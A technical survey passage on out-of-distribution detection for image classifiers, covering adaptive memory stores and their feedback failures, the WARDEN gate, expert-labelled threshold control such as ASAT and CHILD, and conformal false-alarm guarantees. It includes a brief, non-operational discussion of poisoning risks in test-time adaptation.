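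On CIFAR-100, OODD missed 24.7% of clearly different outliers such as digits and textures, compared with 53.7% for ordinary nearest neighbours. The gain was much smaller for outliers that resemble the known classes (57.0% against 61.2%), and using the largest logit as the score did slightly better, missing 55.5%. On ImageNet, OODD didn't reduce the miss rate for outliers that resemble the known classes.

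Yang and colleagues also tested streams in which the type of outlier changed. Without OODD, the detector missed 51.8% of house numbers. With OODD, it missed 8.1% when house numbers were the first type to arrive and about 18% when they came later. The queue keeps the least familiar inputs it has ever received, so earlier outliers may have kept some house numbers out.

*Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (2025) describes a related detector for graph data that updates both a queue of familiar inputs and a queue of outliers. The detector stores borderline inputs in each queue to track the boundary between the two groups, but these are also the inputs a detector is most likely to misclassify.

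### TTL: learned descriptions of outliers

Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *TTL*, store text features instead of image features. Their method, test-time textual learning, works with the vision-language model CLIP. Besides CLIP's usual text for each known class, it adds a second one and trains the words before the class name to match outliers. If t_c are the original texts and u_c the added ones, the outlier probability of image x is

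p(x) = Σ_c s(x, u_c) / [Σ_c s(x, t_c) + Σ_c s(x, u_c)]

where s grows exponentially with the cosine similarity between image and text. The added texts start as copies of the originals, so p is 50% for every image at first. TTL then works as follows:

1. Score the images with a frozen detector, and split them into likely familiar images and likely outliers at the point that leaves the least variation within the two groups.
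2. After every 64 images, train the added texts to raise p for the likely outliers and lower it for the likely familiar images.
3. Split the likely outliers again by their values of p. Raise p further for the upper group and lower it for the other, which probably contains misjudged familiar images.
4. Store the features of the trained texts, and keep the 2,048 that least resemble the texts for known classes.
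5. Take the frozen detector's score for an image and subtract a multiple of the image's highest similarity to a stored text.

The labels in step 1 come from a frozen detector, so TTL's mistakes don't change them. Step 3 is less protected because it relies on p, which depends on the texts being trained. If some familiar images already have a high p, step 3 raises it further.

Like DART, TTL splits a batch into two groups even when it contains no outliers. The training loss gives both groups the same total weight, regardless of size. If the detector wrongly puts one of 64 familiar images in the outlier group, that image counts as much as the other 63 combined.

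TTL reduced the average miss rate on ImageNet from 42.8% to 12.5% with MCM, a detector that applies softmax to CLIP's similarities. The supplement to *TTL* also contains less favourable results. In the next table, MCM-Var and MCM-Entropy are weaker variants of MCM, and FA is a detector that needs training in advance.

| Frozen detector | Known classes and outliers | AUROC without TTL | AUROC with TTL |
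|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | ImageNet, usual outliers | 90.8% | 97.3% |
| MaxLogit | ImageNet, usual outliers | 83.9% | 91.5% |
| MCM-Var | ImageNet, usual outliers | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| MCM-Entropy | ImageNet, usual outliers | 68.6% | 58.6% |
| MCM | ImageNet, similar outliers | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| FA | ImageNet, similar outliers | 78.0% | 83.3% |
| MCM | CIFAR-100, similar outliers | 70.5% | 82.3% |

An operator can't predict TTL's effect from the frozen detector's AUROC alone. The two detectors that TTL made much worse started with an AUROC of about 69%, while on CIFAR-100 it added almost 12 points to a detector that started only slightly higher. Ye and colleagues conclude that adaptation stops helping only when the frozen detector is close to random, but 69% is well above chance. Without labelled outliers, an operator wouldn't know the frozen AUROC either.

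The gains were stable when Ye and colleagues shuffled the stream in three ways, with AUROC between 97.2% and 97.3%. Shuffling spreads the outliers fairly evenly, so this doesn't test a stream in which outliers arrive in bursts.

### How one wrong entry leads to others

Suppose a detector stores a pedestrian in fog as an outlier. The next foggy pedestrian resembles the stored one and gets a lower score, so the detector is more likely to store it too. A store of familiar inputs has the opposite problem. If it contains one Chinese sign, later Chinese signs look more familiar, so the detector can add them more easily.

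This loop can occur only if the stored inputs affect the score that controls admission, as they do in AdaODD. OODD avoids it by admitting inputs based only on S_in, which compares each input with fixed training features. Its queue can still fill with familiar images if there aren't enough outliers, and those images then lower the final scores of others like them. Yang and colleagues found that a very long queue makes detection worse for this reason.

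A detector can perform very badly when it collects its own examples of outliers. Zhang and colleagues tested a score that compares an input's distance to stored familiar images with its distance to stored outliers. With real outliers stored from the start, AUROC was 99.8%. When the outlier store started empty and the detector filled it with low-confidence inputs, AUROC fell to 1.8%, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. This could happen if the outlier store filled with familiar images, because other familiar images would then be closer to the stored "outliers" than real outliers are. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong entries and the initially empty store, but they didn't test the two causes separately.

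### The urn model

Balachandran tried to predict when this feedback ruins a store by modelling it on a *Pólya urn*, from which a person repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws affect later ones, much as early mistakes affect later admissions.

Let ρ be the *impurity* of the store, the share of entries that are there by mistake. Suppose a detector adds m inputs from a batch, bringing the total to n, and q(ρ) is the share of new entries that it expects to be wrong. Apart from random variation, the new impurity is

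ρ_new = ρ + (m/n) [q(ρ) − ρ]

Impurity rises when the new entries are worse on average than the old ones, and falls when they are better. Balachandran's measurements fit a straight line, q(ρ) = a + bρ. Here a is the error rate with a clean store, and b measures how strongly existing mistakes lead to new ones. If b is below one, impurity settles where q(ρ) = ρ, which gives

ρ* = a / (1 − b)

or 100% if the formula gives more than that. If b is one or more, even a tiny a eventually leads to complete impurity.

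If a = 0.045 and b = 0.95, 4.5% of new entries are wrong when the store is clean, and 52% (0.045 + 0.95 × 0.5) are wrong when the store is 50% impure. The store therefore keeps getting worse, and its impurity settles at 0.045 / (1 − 0.95) = 90%. With b = 0.5 and the same a, it would settle at 9%.

These coefficients are close to Balachandran's averages over all his streams, but the averages exaggerate the role of feedback. Streams with few outliers produce more impure stores and more wrong admissions than streams with many outliers. Pooling them therefore makes impurity and wrong admissions rise together even if neither causes the other. Balachandran acknowledges that the steep average slope comes from the admission rule and gives separate coefficients for each share of outliers. The last column below shows the formula's results with these separate coefficients.

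| Outliers in the stream | a | b | Predicted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

Without feedback, impurity would equal a. At 1% outliers, feedback adds only about three percentage points, because almost every admission is wrong even without it. Feedback matters much more at 10% outliers, where it raises impurity from 17% to 74%.

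### Why rare outliers and bursts are dangerous

Balachandran's detectors store a fixed share of each batch, whether or not it contains outliers. Suppose a detector stores the six least familiar images from every batch of 64, and 1% of the images are outliers. In 100 batches, it stores 600 images but receives only 64 outliers. Even with a perfect ranking, at least 89% of the stored images are not outliers. If all 64 outliers arrive in one batch, the detector can store only six of them, and 99% of the stored images are not outliers.

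The published AdaODD and OODD algorithms do not use this fixed share, although Balachandran treats it as a feature of both. AdaODD stores inputs according to a threshold, and OODD lets less familiar inputs replace more familiar ones. Balachandran's versions also discard the oldest entries when the store is full, and his version of AdaODD stores only likely familiar inputs. His results therefore apply directly to simplified versions of the two methods.

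The published methods could still have trouble when outliers are rare. If 1% of 10,000 images are outliers, AdaODD with γ = 1 and an initial false-alarm rate of 5% would flag about 495 of the 9,900 familiar images and at most 100 outliers, so at least 83% of the images it first flags would be familiar. At the same outlier rate, more than 200,000 images must arrive before there are enough outliers to fill OODD's 2,048-place queue for ImageNet.

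Yang and colleagues ran one test with 100 outliers among 10,000 familiar images to compare ways of filling the queue at the start. The versions soon reached similar AUROCs, which suggests that the choice of starting entries matters little. But the test is weak evidence that the queue improves on a frozen detector when outliers are rare.

### What the simplified detectors lost

Balachandran reused the 96 settings from his test of fixed thresholds, each a combination of encoder, known classes and outliers. In each setting, he varied the share of outliers from 1% to 50% and sent them either shuffled or in bursts.

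The largest losses came from bursty streams with at most 10% outliers. On these streams, the simplified OODD lost an average of 0.163 AUROC compared with the same detector without adaptation, and more than 90% of its stored "outliers" were familiar. The preprint's abstract gives the loss as "up to 0.163", but the main text shows that this is the mean. The worst combination lost 0.41, and all 96 combinations lost some AUROC when bursty streams had 1% outliers. The simplified AdaODD lost only 0.026 on average.

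Balachandran repeated the tests with five new random seeds. The simplified OODD lost 0.114 on average, about 30% less than before, while the simplified AdaODD lost 0.028. The damage is therefore repeatable in his set-up, although its size depends on the seeds.

The loss also depends on the share of each batch that a detector stores. In a smaller test of the simplified OODD, the average loss rose from 0.08 when it stored 5% of each batch to 0.37 when it stored half.

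An operator watching only the alarms might not notice the failure. At a fixed threshold, the simplified OODD flagged almost nothing as its ranking collapsed, so its false-alarm rate fell towards zero, which would have looked like good performance.

The evidence for a sharp threshold is weaker than the evidence for the damage. Balachandran defines the critical share of outliers as the lowest share at which impurity reaches 50%, and reports that the model predicts it to within a factor of about three in all 96 combinations. But impurity was highest at 1%, the lowest share he tested, so this definition will often make the critical share 1% almost automatically. All the measured values of b for the simplified OODD were also below one, so the tests never reached the regime where feedback alone guarantees complete impurity.

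Balachandran is the preprint's only author and ran the replication himself. He plans to release the code only once the paper is accepted. The detectors' developers provide some independent support for the general problem: the reversed ranking, the effect of long queues, and a warning from Ye and colleagues that misjudged familiar images gain influence from batch to batch, which is why TTL tries to remove them. None of this tests the formula a / (1 − b).

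### A frozen reserve as gatekeeper

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, judges each candidate for the outlier store against a fixed reserve of 1,500 familiar inputs and never against the store itself. In his main set-up, it processes a batch of 64 as follows:

1. Score each input with the frozen detector, and count the reserve inputs that look at least as unfamiliar. Add one to the count and divide by 1,501 to get p.
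2. Calculate the evidence e = 0.1 × p^(−0.9), which is large when p is small.
3. Find the largest k for which the k inputs with the most evidence all have e ≥ 640/k, and store those inputs.

The number 640 is the batch size, 64, divided by 0.1, the limit on the expected share of wrong admissions in a batch. Since k can't exceed 64, every admission needs e of at least 10, which means p of about 0.6% or less. The calculation doesn't use the store, so a wrong entry can't make the next one more likely. Balachandran proves that at most 0.62 familiar inputs per batch enter the store on average, with 95% confidence over the choice of reserve. In his main tests, impurity never exceeded 11.1%.

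The rule is very strict. With 1,500 reserve inputs, p can't be lower than 1/1,501, so e can't exceed about 72, and k must be at least nine to satisfy e ≥ 640/k. However strange it looks, a lone Chinese sign can enter the store only if at least eight other inputs in the batch also look extremely unfamiliar.

The proof also assumes that the reserve resembles the familiar inputs arriving now. Balachandran ensured this by taking both from the same held-out data. If the reserve contains clear images and the stream contains foggy ones, more of the familiar images can pass the gate. He proposes a separate calibration method for that problem.

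WARDEN ranks inputs by the frozen detector's score, so the two have the same AUROC by design. The store only feeds a second alarm, which shares the permitted false-alarm rate with the first. In Balachandran's tests, adding the second alarm gave a median increase of zero in the share of outliers caught, which suggests that an operator could delete the store without losing anything. When the frozen detector used the whole permitted false-alarm rate, WARDEN's share of outliers caught was a median of 11 percentage points lower, although WARDEN also had fewer false alarms (5.7% against 9.9%).

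Balachandran found little benefit even from clean stores. Adding thousands of truly familiar inputs changed AUROC by less than 0.5 points, and comparing inputs with a clean store of outliers made the ranking worse. These results are hard to reconcile with the large gains from AdaODD and OODD. He first *whitens* the features, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. This may already give the frozen detector part of the benefit of a store. His simplified versions may also use the stored inputs less effectively than the published methods do. I would therefore not conclude from his tests that the published methods gain nothing from their stores.

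### Deliberate poisoning

A malicious input to an adaptive model can change how the system treats other people's later inputs, while one to a frozen model affects only its own result. An outsider who can submit inputs to an adaptive model might reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, cause false alarms, or make a certain kind of outlier look familiar. This kind of attack is called *poisoning*. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) is one of the earlier papers on the subject.

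The risk depends on what the outsider knows and controls. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that tests with overly strong assumptions may exaggerate it. An outsider might know all or only part of the model, might or might not see other users' inputs, and might have little control over when the malicious inputs arrive. A public service that shares one adapting model among all its users is more exposed than a factory camera that no outsider can reach.

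Su and colleagues tested attacks that don't need access to other users' inputs, and concluded that adaptation methods are more robust than researchers had believed. But they describe their own attack as effective, so their finding doesn't show that adapting on inputs from strangers is safe.

Balachandran tested WARDEN as a defence by making outliers look increasingly like familiar inputs. The false-alarm rate didn't rise, and no familiar inputs entered the store once the outliers were altered more than slightly. But the share of outliers that the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. The gate protects the store but doesn't make the frozen score any harder to fool. He altered the outliers' features directly, not the images or text that an outsider would submit, and left attacks optimised against the gate for future work.

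## How can human labels keep missed outliers within a set limit?

WARDEN keeps wrong entries out of a memory bank, but it doesn't measure how many outliers the detector misses. Nobody can measure this from an unlabelled stream either, because someone has to check an accepted input to know whether it was an outlier. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore use expert labels to set their moving threshold. They aim to keep the miss rate (which they call the "false positive rate") below a limit α while sending the experts as few inputs as possible.

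They limit misses rather than false alarms because a miss on a brain scan can leave a patient with the wrong diagnosis, while a false alarm takes up a specialist's time.

### Estimating misses from partial labels

The system handles each input as follows:

1. Score the input and compare the score with the current threshold.
2. If the score is at or below the threshold, flag the input and ask an expert to label it.
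3. If the score is above the threshold, accept the input, but still ask for a label with probability p.
4. Use all the labels collected so far to choose the threshold for the next input.

The threshold starts at its maximum, so at first the experts label everything.

Only the random checks in step 3 can uncover missed outliers, and they find only a fraction p of them, so each one found counts as 1/p outliers. Suppose p is 0.2, and the experts have found 190 outliers among the flagged inputs and two among the randomly checked ones. Those two represent about ten missed outliers, so the estimated miss rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%. Without this weighting, it would be 2 out of 192, or about 1%.

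*PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for checking content quality, uses the same weighting to estimate how many bad items the system passes automatically. It also caps extreme weights, which steadies the estimate but can make it too low. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) lets the probability of a check vary by input, as long as it never falls below a set minimum, so an operator could check inputs just above the threshold more often. The minimum is necessary because weighting can't make up for inputs that have no chance of being checked.

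### From the estimate to a threshold

The system chooses the lowest threshold λ that satisfies

estimated miss rate(λ) + ψ ≤ α

where ψ is a margin for sampling error. A lower threshold flags fewer familiar inputs, so the lowest safe one saves the most expert time.

In the earlier example with two bell curves, familiar inputs have a mean score of 4, outliers have a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the system knew these distributions, it would need no margin. A 5% limit on missed outliers would give a threshold of 1.645, which accepts 99% of familiar inputs. If the outliers' mean then rose to 2, the system would miss 64% of them at that threshold. Raising the threshold to 3.645 would restore the 5% limit, but the system would then accept only 64% of familiar inputs, and the experts would have to label the rest.

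A change in the familiar inputs alone can't push missed outliers over the limit, because the miss rate depends only on the outliers' scores. If fog lowers the familiar mean from 4 to 3, a threshold of 1.645 still misses 5% of outliers, but it accepts 91% of familiar inputs instead of 99%. Vishwakarma and colleagues found the same pattern when they shifted the familiar scores in a simulation. But real fog would probably change the outliers' scores too, which could raise the miss rate.

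### A margin for every moment and every threshold

The margin in the theorem is

ψ = √( (3c/N) · [2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2L/δ)] )

Here N is the number of outliers observed, L is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The factor c equals 1 − β + β/p², where β is the share of observed outliers that came from random checks. A smaller p gives each outlier from a random check more weight, which makes the estimate noisier and requires a wider margin.

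An ordinary 95% confidence bound covers one threshold at one moment, both fixed in advance. This system compares many thresholds and takes the lowest that passes, so it tends to pick one whose estimated miss rate is too low by chance. It also repeats the choice after every input. If 20 independent choices each had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 64%, though the real risk grows more slowly because successive choices share most of their data. For the related problem of prediction sets, *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) defines a stronger guarantee, which is that every risk in the sequence stays within the limit with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

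The log log term in ψ accounts for the repetition over time. As the number of outliers N grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, log log N rises only from 1.9 to 2.6. The log(2L/δ) term accounts for the choice among thresholds.

The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the miss rate stays at or below α once cN reaches 173 log(8/δ), which is about 640 outliers if c is 1 and δ is 0.2. It assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed mixture of familiar inputs and outliers, and that neither group's scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

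Real data can easily violate the independence assumption. If a car films the same fallen tree in 100 successive frames, the formula counts 100 outliers, although together the frames contain little more information than a single frame.

The method also relies on correct labels, and the accepted outliers may be the hardest for experts to recognise. If experts identify every flagged outlier but only 70% of the accepted ones they check, an estimated miss rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 7%.

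### How long the experts have to label everything

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested the method on simulated scores with a 5% limit and p = 0.2. The table gives the average number of inputs the system received before it found a usable threshold, and before its miss rate settled within 2.5 points or one point of the limit. A miss rate far below the limit is safe, but it means the system sends more familiar inputs to the experts than necessary.

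| Outliers in the stream | Usable threshold | Within 2.5 points | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 37,534 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 32,473 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 17,312 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 6,500 | 40,240 |

The first column of results corresponds to about 354 outliers in every row. The experts have to find about that many before the detector can accept any inputs on its own, so their initial workload is largest where outliers are rare. If 0.1% of inputs were outliers, the experts would have to label about 354,000 inputs first. The last column varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 38,000 inputs in the bottom row.

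These waiting times don't come from the margin in the theorem. Vishwakarma and colleagues considered its constants too pessimistic and used a heuristic margin instead:

ψ_h = 0.5 · √( (c/N) · [log log(0.75cN) + log(1/δ)] )

With δ = 0.2 and c = 1, this margin falls to 5% after about 330 outliers. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, the proven margin would need about 17,000 outliers to reach 5%, roughly 50 times as many. If 20% of inputs are outliers, the system would have to process about 83,000 inputs before it had a usable threshold. The heuristic system started accepting inputs after 354 outliers, before the theorem's guarantee could apply.

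Vishwakarma and colleagues chose the heuristic constants by simulating tosses of a fair coin and picking values for which the interval failed less than 5% of the time. They averaged the failures at each number of tosses separately, so the simulation doesn't test whether the interval holds at all times at once. The experiments therefore show the method's speed with a different margin from the one for which the guarantee is proven.

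Even so, the heuristic margin worked well in the tests. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and nearest-neighbour scores, a fixed threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images missed far more outliers than the 5% limit allows. Moving the threshold without a safety margin also broke the limit, but moving it with the heuristic margin stayed within it.

### When the outliers change

If a new kind of outlier appears, the old labels come from the wrong distribution. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore add a sliding window, so that the miss rate is estimated from only the most recent outliers that experts have identified. A short window adapts faster, but its margin can't shrink as far. With 5,000 outliers, the heuristic margin is about 1.5 percentage points, so the system must aim for an estimated miss rate of about 3.5% to stay within a 5% limit.

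Even with a window, the miss rate exceeds the limit for a while after the outliers change. Suppose the window holds 5,000 outliers with a mean score of 0, and the threshold misses 3.5% of them. If new outliers arrive with a mean score of 2, the same threshold misses 57% of the new ones. After the first 100 have arrived, the window's estimate of the miss rate at that threshold is only about 4.6%. The system starts to raise the threshold immediately, but it can't raise it far enough until many more old outliers have left the window.

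A restart is more cautious. When the system detects a change, it empties the window and returns the threshold to its maximum, so the experts label everything again. This prevents further misses but not those before detection. In the simulated tests, the system detected the change early with a window of 5,000, but its threshold never got close to the best one afterwards. Vishwakarma and colleagues considered 10,000 a good compromise. If the system needs another 354 outliers after a restart, the experts have to label about 1,770 inputs when 20% are outliers and about 14,000 when 2.5% are.

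As written, the published rule for detecting a change should almost never trigger. It declares a change when the estimate at the last threshold, *minus* the margin, exceeds the limit. But the system has just chosen that threshold so that the estimate *plus* the margin is within the limit, and one more label hardly changes an estimate based on thousands of outliers. Vishwakarma and colleagues do report detection times, so their code may test an older threshold.

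### ASAT: a score that learns from the labels

With a fixed score, the threshold is the only thing that the labels can improve. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2026), in *ASAT*, use them to train the score as well. The name stands for "adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold". The image classifier stays frozen, and a small two-layer network turns its features into a new score. After the experts have found enough new outliers (100 at first, and later 500 or 1,000), ASAT works as follows:

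1. Train the small network to accept as many stored familiar images as possible, with a penalty for accepting known outliers.
2. Discard the threshold from this training, because the penalty doesn't guarantee that it meets the limit.
3. Calculate a new threshold from the weighted estimate and a safety margin.
4. Switch to the new score only if it clearly accepts more of the stored familiar images.

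Retraining the score, unlike moving only the threshold, may make it better at recognising the outliers it was trained on than new ones. If it misses 2% of its training outliers and 8% of new ones, an estimate from the training outliers would put the system well within a 5% limit when it actually exceeds that limit.

The first version of *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) stated the guarantee for an estimate that reuses all past outliers. The version that Yamada and colleagues published in 2026 proves it only for a "calibration-safe" variant. This variant estimates each new score's miss rate from outliers that arrive after that score is trained, and keeps the previous score in use until the new one has a safe threshold. The proof allows the k-th score a failure probability of δ/(2k²), so the total is at most about 0.82δ however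 many scores the system deploys.

The experiments, however, use the version that reuses old outliers, with heuristic constants. Yamada and colleagues say this explicitly and leave the question of why reuse does so little harm to future work. The proven version would be very slow. With δ = 0.2 and 1,000 candidate thresholds, it needs about 29,000 outliers to bring its margin down to 5%, and that many again for every new score. The simulated streams contained only about 20,000 outliers in total.

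ASAT kept the miss rate below 5% on CIFAR-10 when the outliers did not change. At first it accepted fewer familiar images than the system with a fixed score, because its wider margin needs more labels. Later it accepted more than the fixed score could at best accept within the limit. Starting from the energy score, it increased the acceptance of familiar images by more than 40% towards the end of the stream. An ordinary two-class network trained on the same kind of labels, but without a safety margin, exceeded the limit.

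Simulations also show that stricter limits require many more inputs. With 20% outliers, ASAT found its first usable threshold after 672 inputs for a 10% limit, 2,534 for a 5% limit and 66,004 for a 1% limit. Cutting the limit from 5% to 1% took 26 times as many inputs, close to the 25 times the formula suggests, because the margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of outliers.

After the outliers changed, ASAT at first exceeded the limit by more than the fixed score did. Yamada and colleagues expected this because the learned score specialises in the old outliers. ASAT then recovered quickly and accepted more of the familiar images. The violations occurred when the outliers changed from digits, house numbers and textures to images that look more like the familiar classes, but not after the opposite change.

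Yamada and colleagues averaged the miss rate over the last 50,000 inputs in these tests, so the true peaks were probably higher than the plots show. If a system missed 60% of outliers for 2,000 inputs and 4% for the other 48,000, the average would be 6.2%. They haven't tested blur, noise or other covariate shifts, which they list as future work.

### CHILD: corrections from reviewed cases

Some hospitals couldn't afford to have specialists label every flagged scan and a fifth of the rest. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead limits physician review to 5% of cases. It works with any existing detector and requires no retraining.

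To choose cases for review, CHILD splits all past scores into two groups at a point τ, using the same rule as TTL. It asks for a review when a score falls in a narrow band just above τ, among the cases that look slightly more familiar than not. A mistake there is likely to be a missed outlier. CHILD then stores the features of each reviewed case as familiar or as an outlier, and corrects the raw score s of every later case:

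s_final = s + 0.08 · (S_in − S_out + H)

S_in and S_out are the case's highest cosine similarities to a stored familiar case and a stored outlier. If either similarity is at least 0.8, H is +1 when the familiar case is closer and −1 when the outlier is closer. Otherwise, H is 0. For example, a scan with s = 0.50, S_in = 0.6 and S_out = 0.9 gets a final score of 0.50 + 0.08 × (−0.3 − 1) = 0.396. Linear recalibration also uses other inputs to correct scores, but it has no labels showing which raw scores are wrong.

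Ye, Lu and colleagues added CHILD to OODD, the detector with a queue of likely outliers. The table gives FPR95. For the last column, they kept CHILD's full correction but picked the cases for review at random.

| Medical images | OODD | With CHILD | With random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 85.4% | 67.7% | 70.0% |
| SD-198 (skin diseases) | 75.7% | 73.7% | 82.0% |
| NCT-CRC (colorectal tissue) | 51.3% | 22.4% | 17.9% |
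| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 78.1% | 77.2% | 80.1% |
| Average | 72.6% | 60.3% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from two of the four datasets, and most of it remains when the cases for human review are chosen at random. The choice of cases matters on SD-198, but random selection did better on NCT-CRC. The human labels made a clear difference, as the average miss rate was 70.4% when the detector's own guesses replaced them.

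The tests used the benchmarks' own labels and involved no physicians, so they don't show how often a busy physician would disagree with those labels. On the ISIC images, ReAct, which uses no labels, missed 69.8% of the outliers, only two percentage points more than CHILD.

CHILD sets no limit on misses. Its average miss rate of 60% is far above the 5% that Vishwakarma and colleagues aim for, although their limit would force the detector to flag far more of the familiar cases. CHILD also can't estimate its own miss rate, because it never sends cases with scores far above τ for review. If the detector gave such a score to a rare disease it had never seen, no physician would review the case. A hospital could add random checks of accepted cases to CHILD, but it would also need a threshold rule that accounts for how each review changes later scores.

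### What the labels cost

The table compares how many expert labels each method needs for 100,000 inputs. The first two rows use the same simulated scores, with 20% outliers and a 5% limit on misses. Vishwakarma and colleagues don't report a total, so their figure is calculated for p = 0.2 at the ideal threshold and excludes the initial period of full labelling.

| Method | Inputs that experts label | Labels per 100,000 inputs | Proven limit on misses |
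|---|---|---|---|
| Moving threshold | All flagged inputs and a fraction p of the others | About 42,000 | Yes, for unchanging outliers and the wider margin |
| ASAT | The same | 36,235 (p = 0.05) to 59,535 (p = 0.4) | Yes, for the calibration-safe variant and unchanging outliers |
| CHILD | Some borderline inputs | At most 5,000 | None |

When Yamada and colleagues cut p from 0.2 to 0.05, the number of labels fell by only 22%, from 46,229 to 36,235, because the experts still had to label every flagged input. The miss rate and the acceptance of familiar inputs hardly changed.

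Random checks make up most of the experts' work when outliers are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers, and the scores follow the bell curves with means of 4 and 0. With a threshold of 1.645, the detector flags about 187 inputs and misses five outliers. With p = 0.2, the experts also check about 1,960 accepted inputs and find, on average, one of the five missed outliers. A smaller p reduces the daily workload, but the experts still make about 2,000 random checks for each missed outlier they find.

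## Can the false-alarm rate be controlled without labels?

Developers can limit false alarms without labels from the stream, provided that the familiar inputs don't change. False alarms involve only familiar inputs, and developers usually have plenty of those before deployment. Expert labels can limit missed outliers, but someone has to keep supplying them for as long as the system runs.

### Comparing an input with held-out scores

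Suppose the developers set aside n familiar inputs that played no part in training, and score them all. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare a new input x with this calibration set by calculating its *conformal p-value*:

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out inputs that score S(x) or lower) / (n + 1)

If three of 99 held-out scores are at or below the new input's score, p is 4/100, or 0.04. An operator who flags inputs with p ≤ 0.05 would flag this one.

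This rule flags 5% of familiar inputs on average if the new familiar input is *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the 100 inputs is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new input's score is then equally likely to take any rank, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest five. This result doesn't depend on the network or the shape of the score distribution. WARDEN's gate uses the same p-value.

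The limit holds even for a useless score. A detector that assigned scores at random would flag 5% of familiar inputs and only 5% of outliers.

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) use held-out familiar images to calibrate a recent detector, which runs a generative model backwards to turn an image into noise and then checks whether the noise looks random. They point out that with a poorly trained generative model, the detector would miss more outliers but its false-alarm rate wouldn't rise. However, their tests count corrupted CIFAR-10 images as outliers. An operator who expects the classifier to handle blurred images would consider alarms on them false, and the guarantee on the false-alarm rate doesn't cover those alarms.

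When outliers are rare, most alarms can be false even at a 5% false-alarm rate. Bates and colleagues therefore also limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. To keep this rate at or below a target α, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure achieves this on average with conformal p-values, even though the p-values all depend on the same calibration set.

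The procedure needs a large calibration set. With 99 calibration scores, p can't be lower than 0.01, so for 1,000 inputs and a 10% limit, the procedure flags either at least 100 inputs or none. With 9,999 scores, it can flag a single extreme input.

### The calibration set in hand

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn, but they usually have only one. Across calibration sets of n scores, the true false-alarm rate at a cut-off α follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 99 scores and a cut-off of 0.05, this is Beta(5, 95). Its mean is 5%, but the rate exceeds 5% for 44% of calibration sets and 7.5% for 13%.

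More traffic doesn't average out this error, because the detector compares every input with the same 99 scores. The shared error can also add up when an operator combines p-values to test whether a whole batch is familiar. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a standard way to combine them, gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of 5% for a large batch three times the size of the calibration set.

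A larger calibration set helps, but stricter limits need more data. With 1,600 scores, a true rate above 12% is very unlikely under a 10% limit, but a rate above 1.5% is still quite possible under a 1% limit.

An operator can also ask for a stronger guarantee, such as that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit for at least 90% of calibration sets. For a single cut-off, the operator can calculate the required threshold from the Beta distribution. With 999 scores, flagging at p ≤ 0.041 instead of 0.05 is enough for a 5% limit. A guarantee that holds for every cut-off at once requires a larger adjustment. In one example with 1,000 scores, Bates and colleagues' correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

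*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gets the same kind of guarantee by testing candidate thresholds in a fixed order. To limit false alarms, an operator would start with the threshold that flags the fewest inputs and check whether the calibration data rule out a false-alarm rate above the limit. If they do, the operator tries the next threshold, and stops at the first failure. Because testing stops there, it needs no extra margin for the number of thresholds, unlike Vishwakarma and colleagues' theorem.

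### How exchangeability fails

Calibration data stop being exchangeable with new inputs once the model learns from them. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) trains a classifier on artificial outliers and uses calibration scores to set how extreme those outliers should be. Because these scores influence training, the method keeps a second calibration set for the final test.

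Adaptive detectors can have the same problem. If the model changes during use, the operator needs at least to rescore the held-out inputs with the current version, or the p-value will compare scores from two different models. Balachandran states that the guarantee then holds for every adaptation rule that uses only the past. This seems too broad, because the past can include the held-out inputs. A model that had memorised them would score them all as more familiar than any new input, and the detector would flag everything. For the guarantee to hold, the held-out inputs can't influence the adaptation at all, even indirectly through earlier alarms.

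Drift breaks exchangeability even if the operator handles the calibration data correctly, because clear images are no longer a fair comparison for foggy ones. In Balachandran's tests, a detector set for 10% false alarms produced 19.4%, while resetting the threshold on fresh familiar data gave 10.0%. With the old threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 times the limit, depending on the type of encoder. Correcting the average and spread of every feature using their true new values removed about 75% of the excess false alarms, but only about 38% when those values had to be estimated during use.

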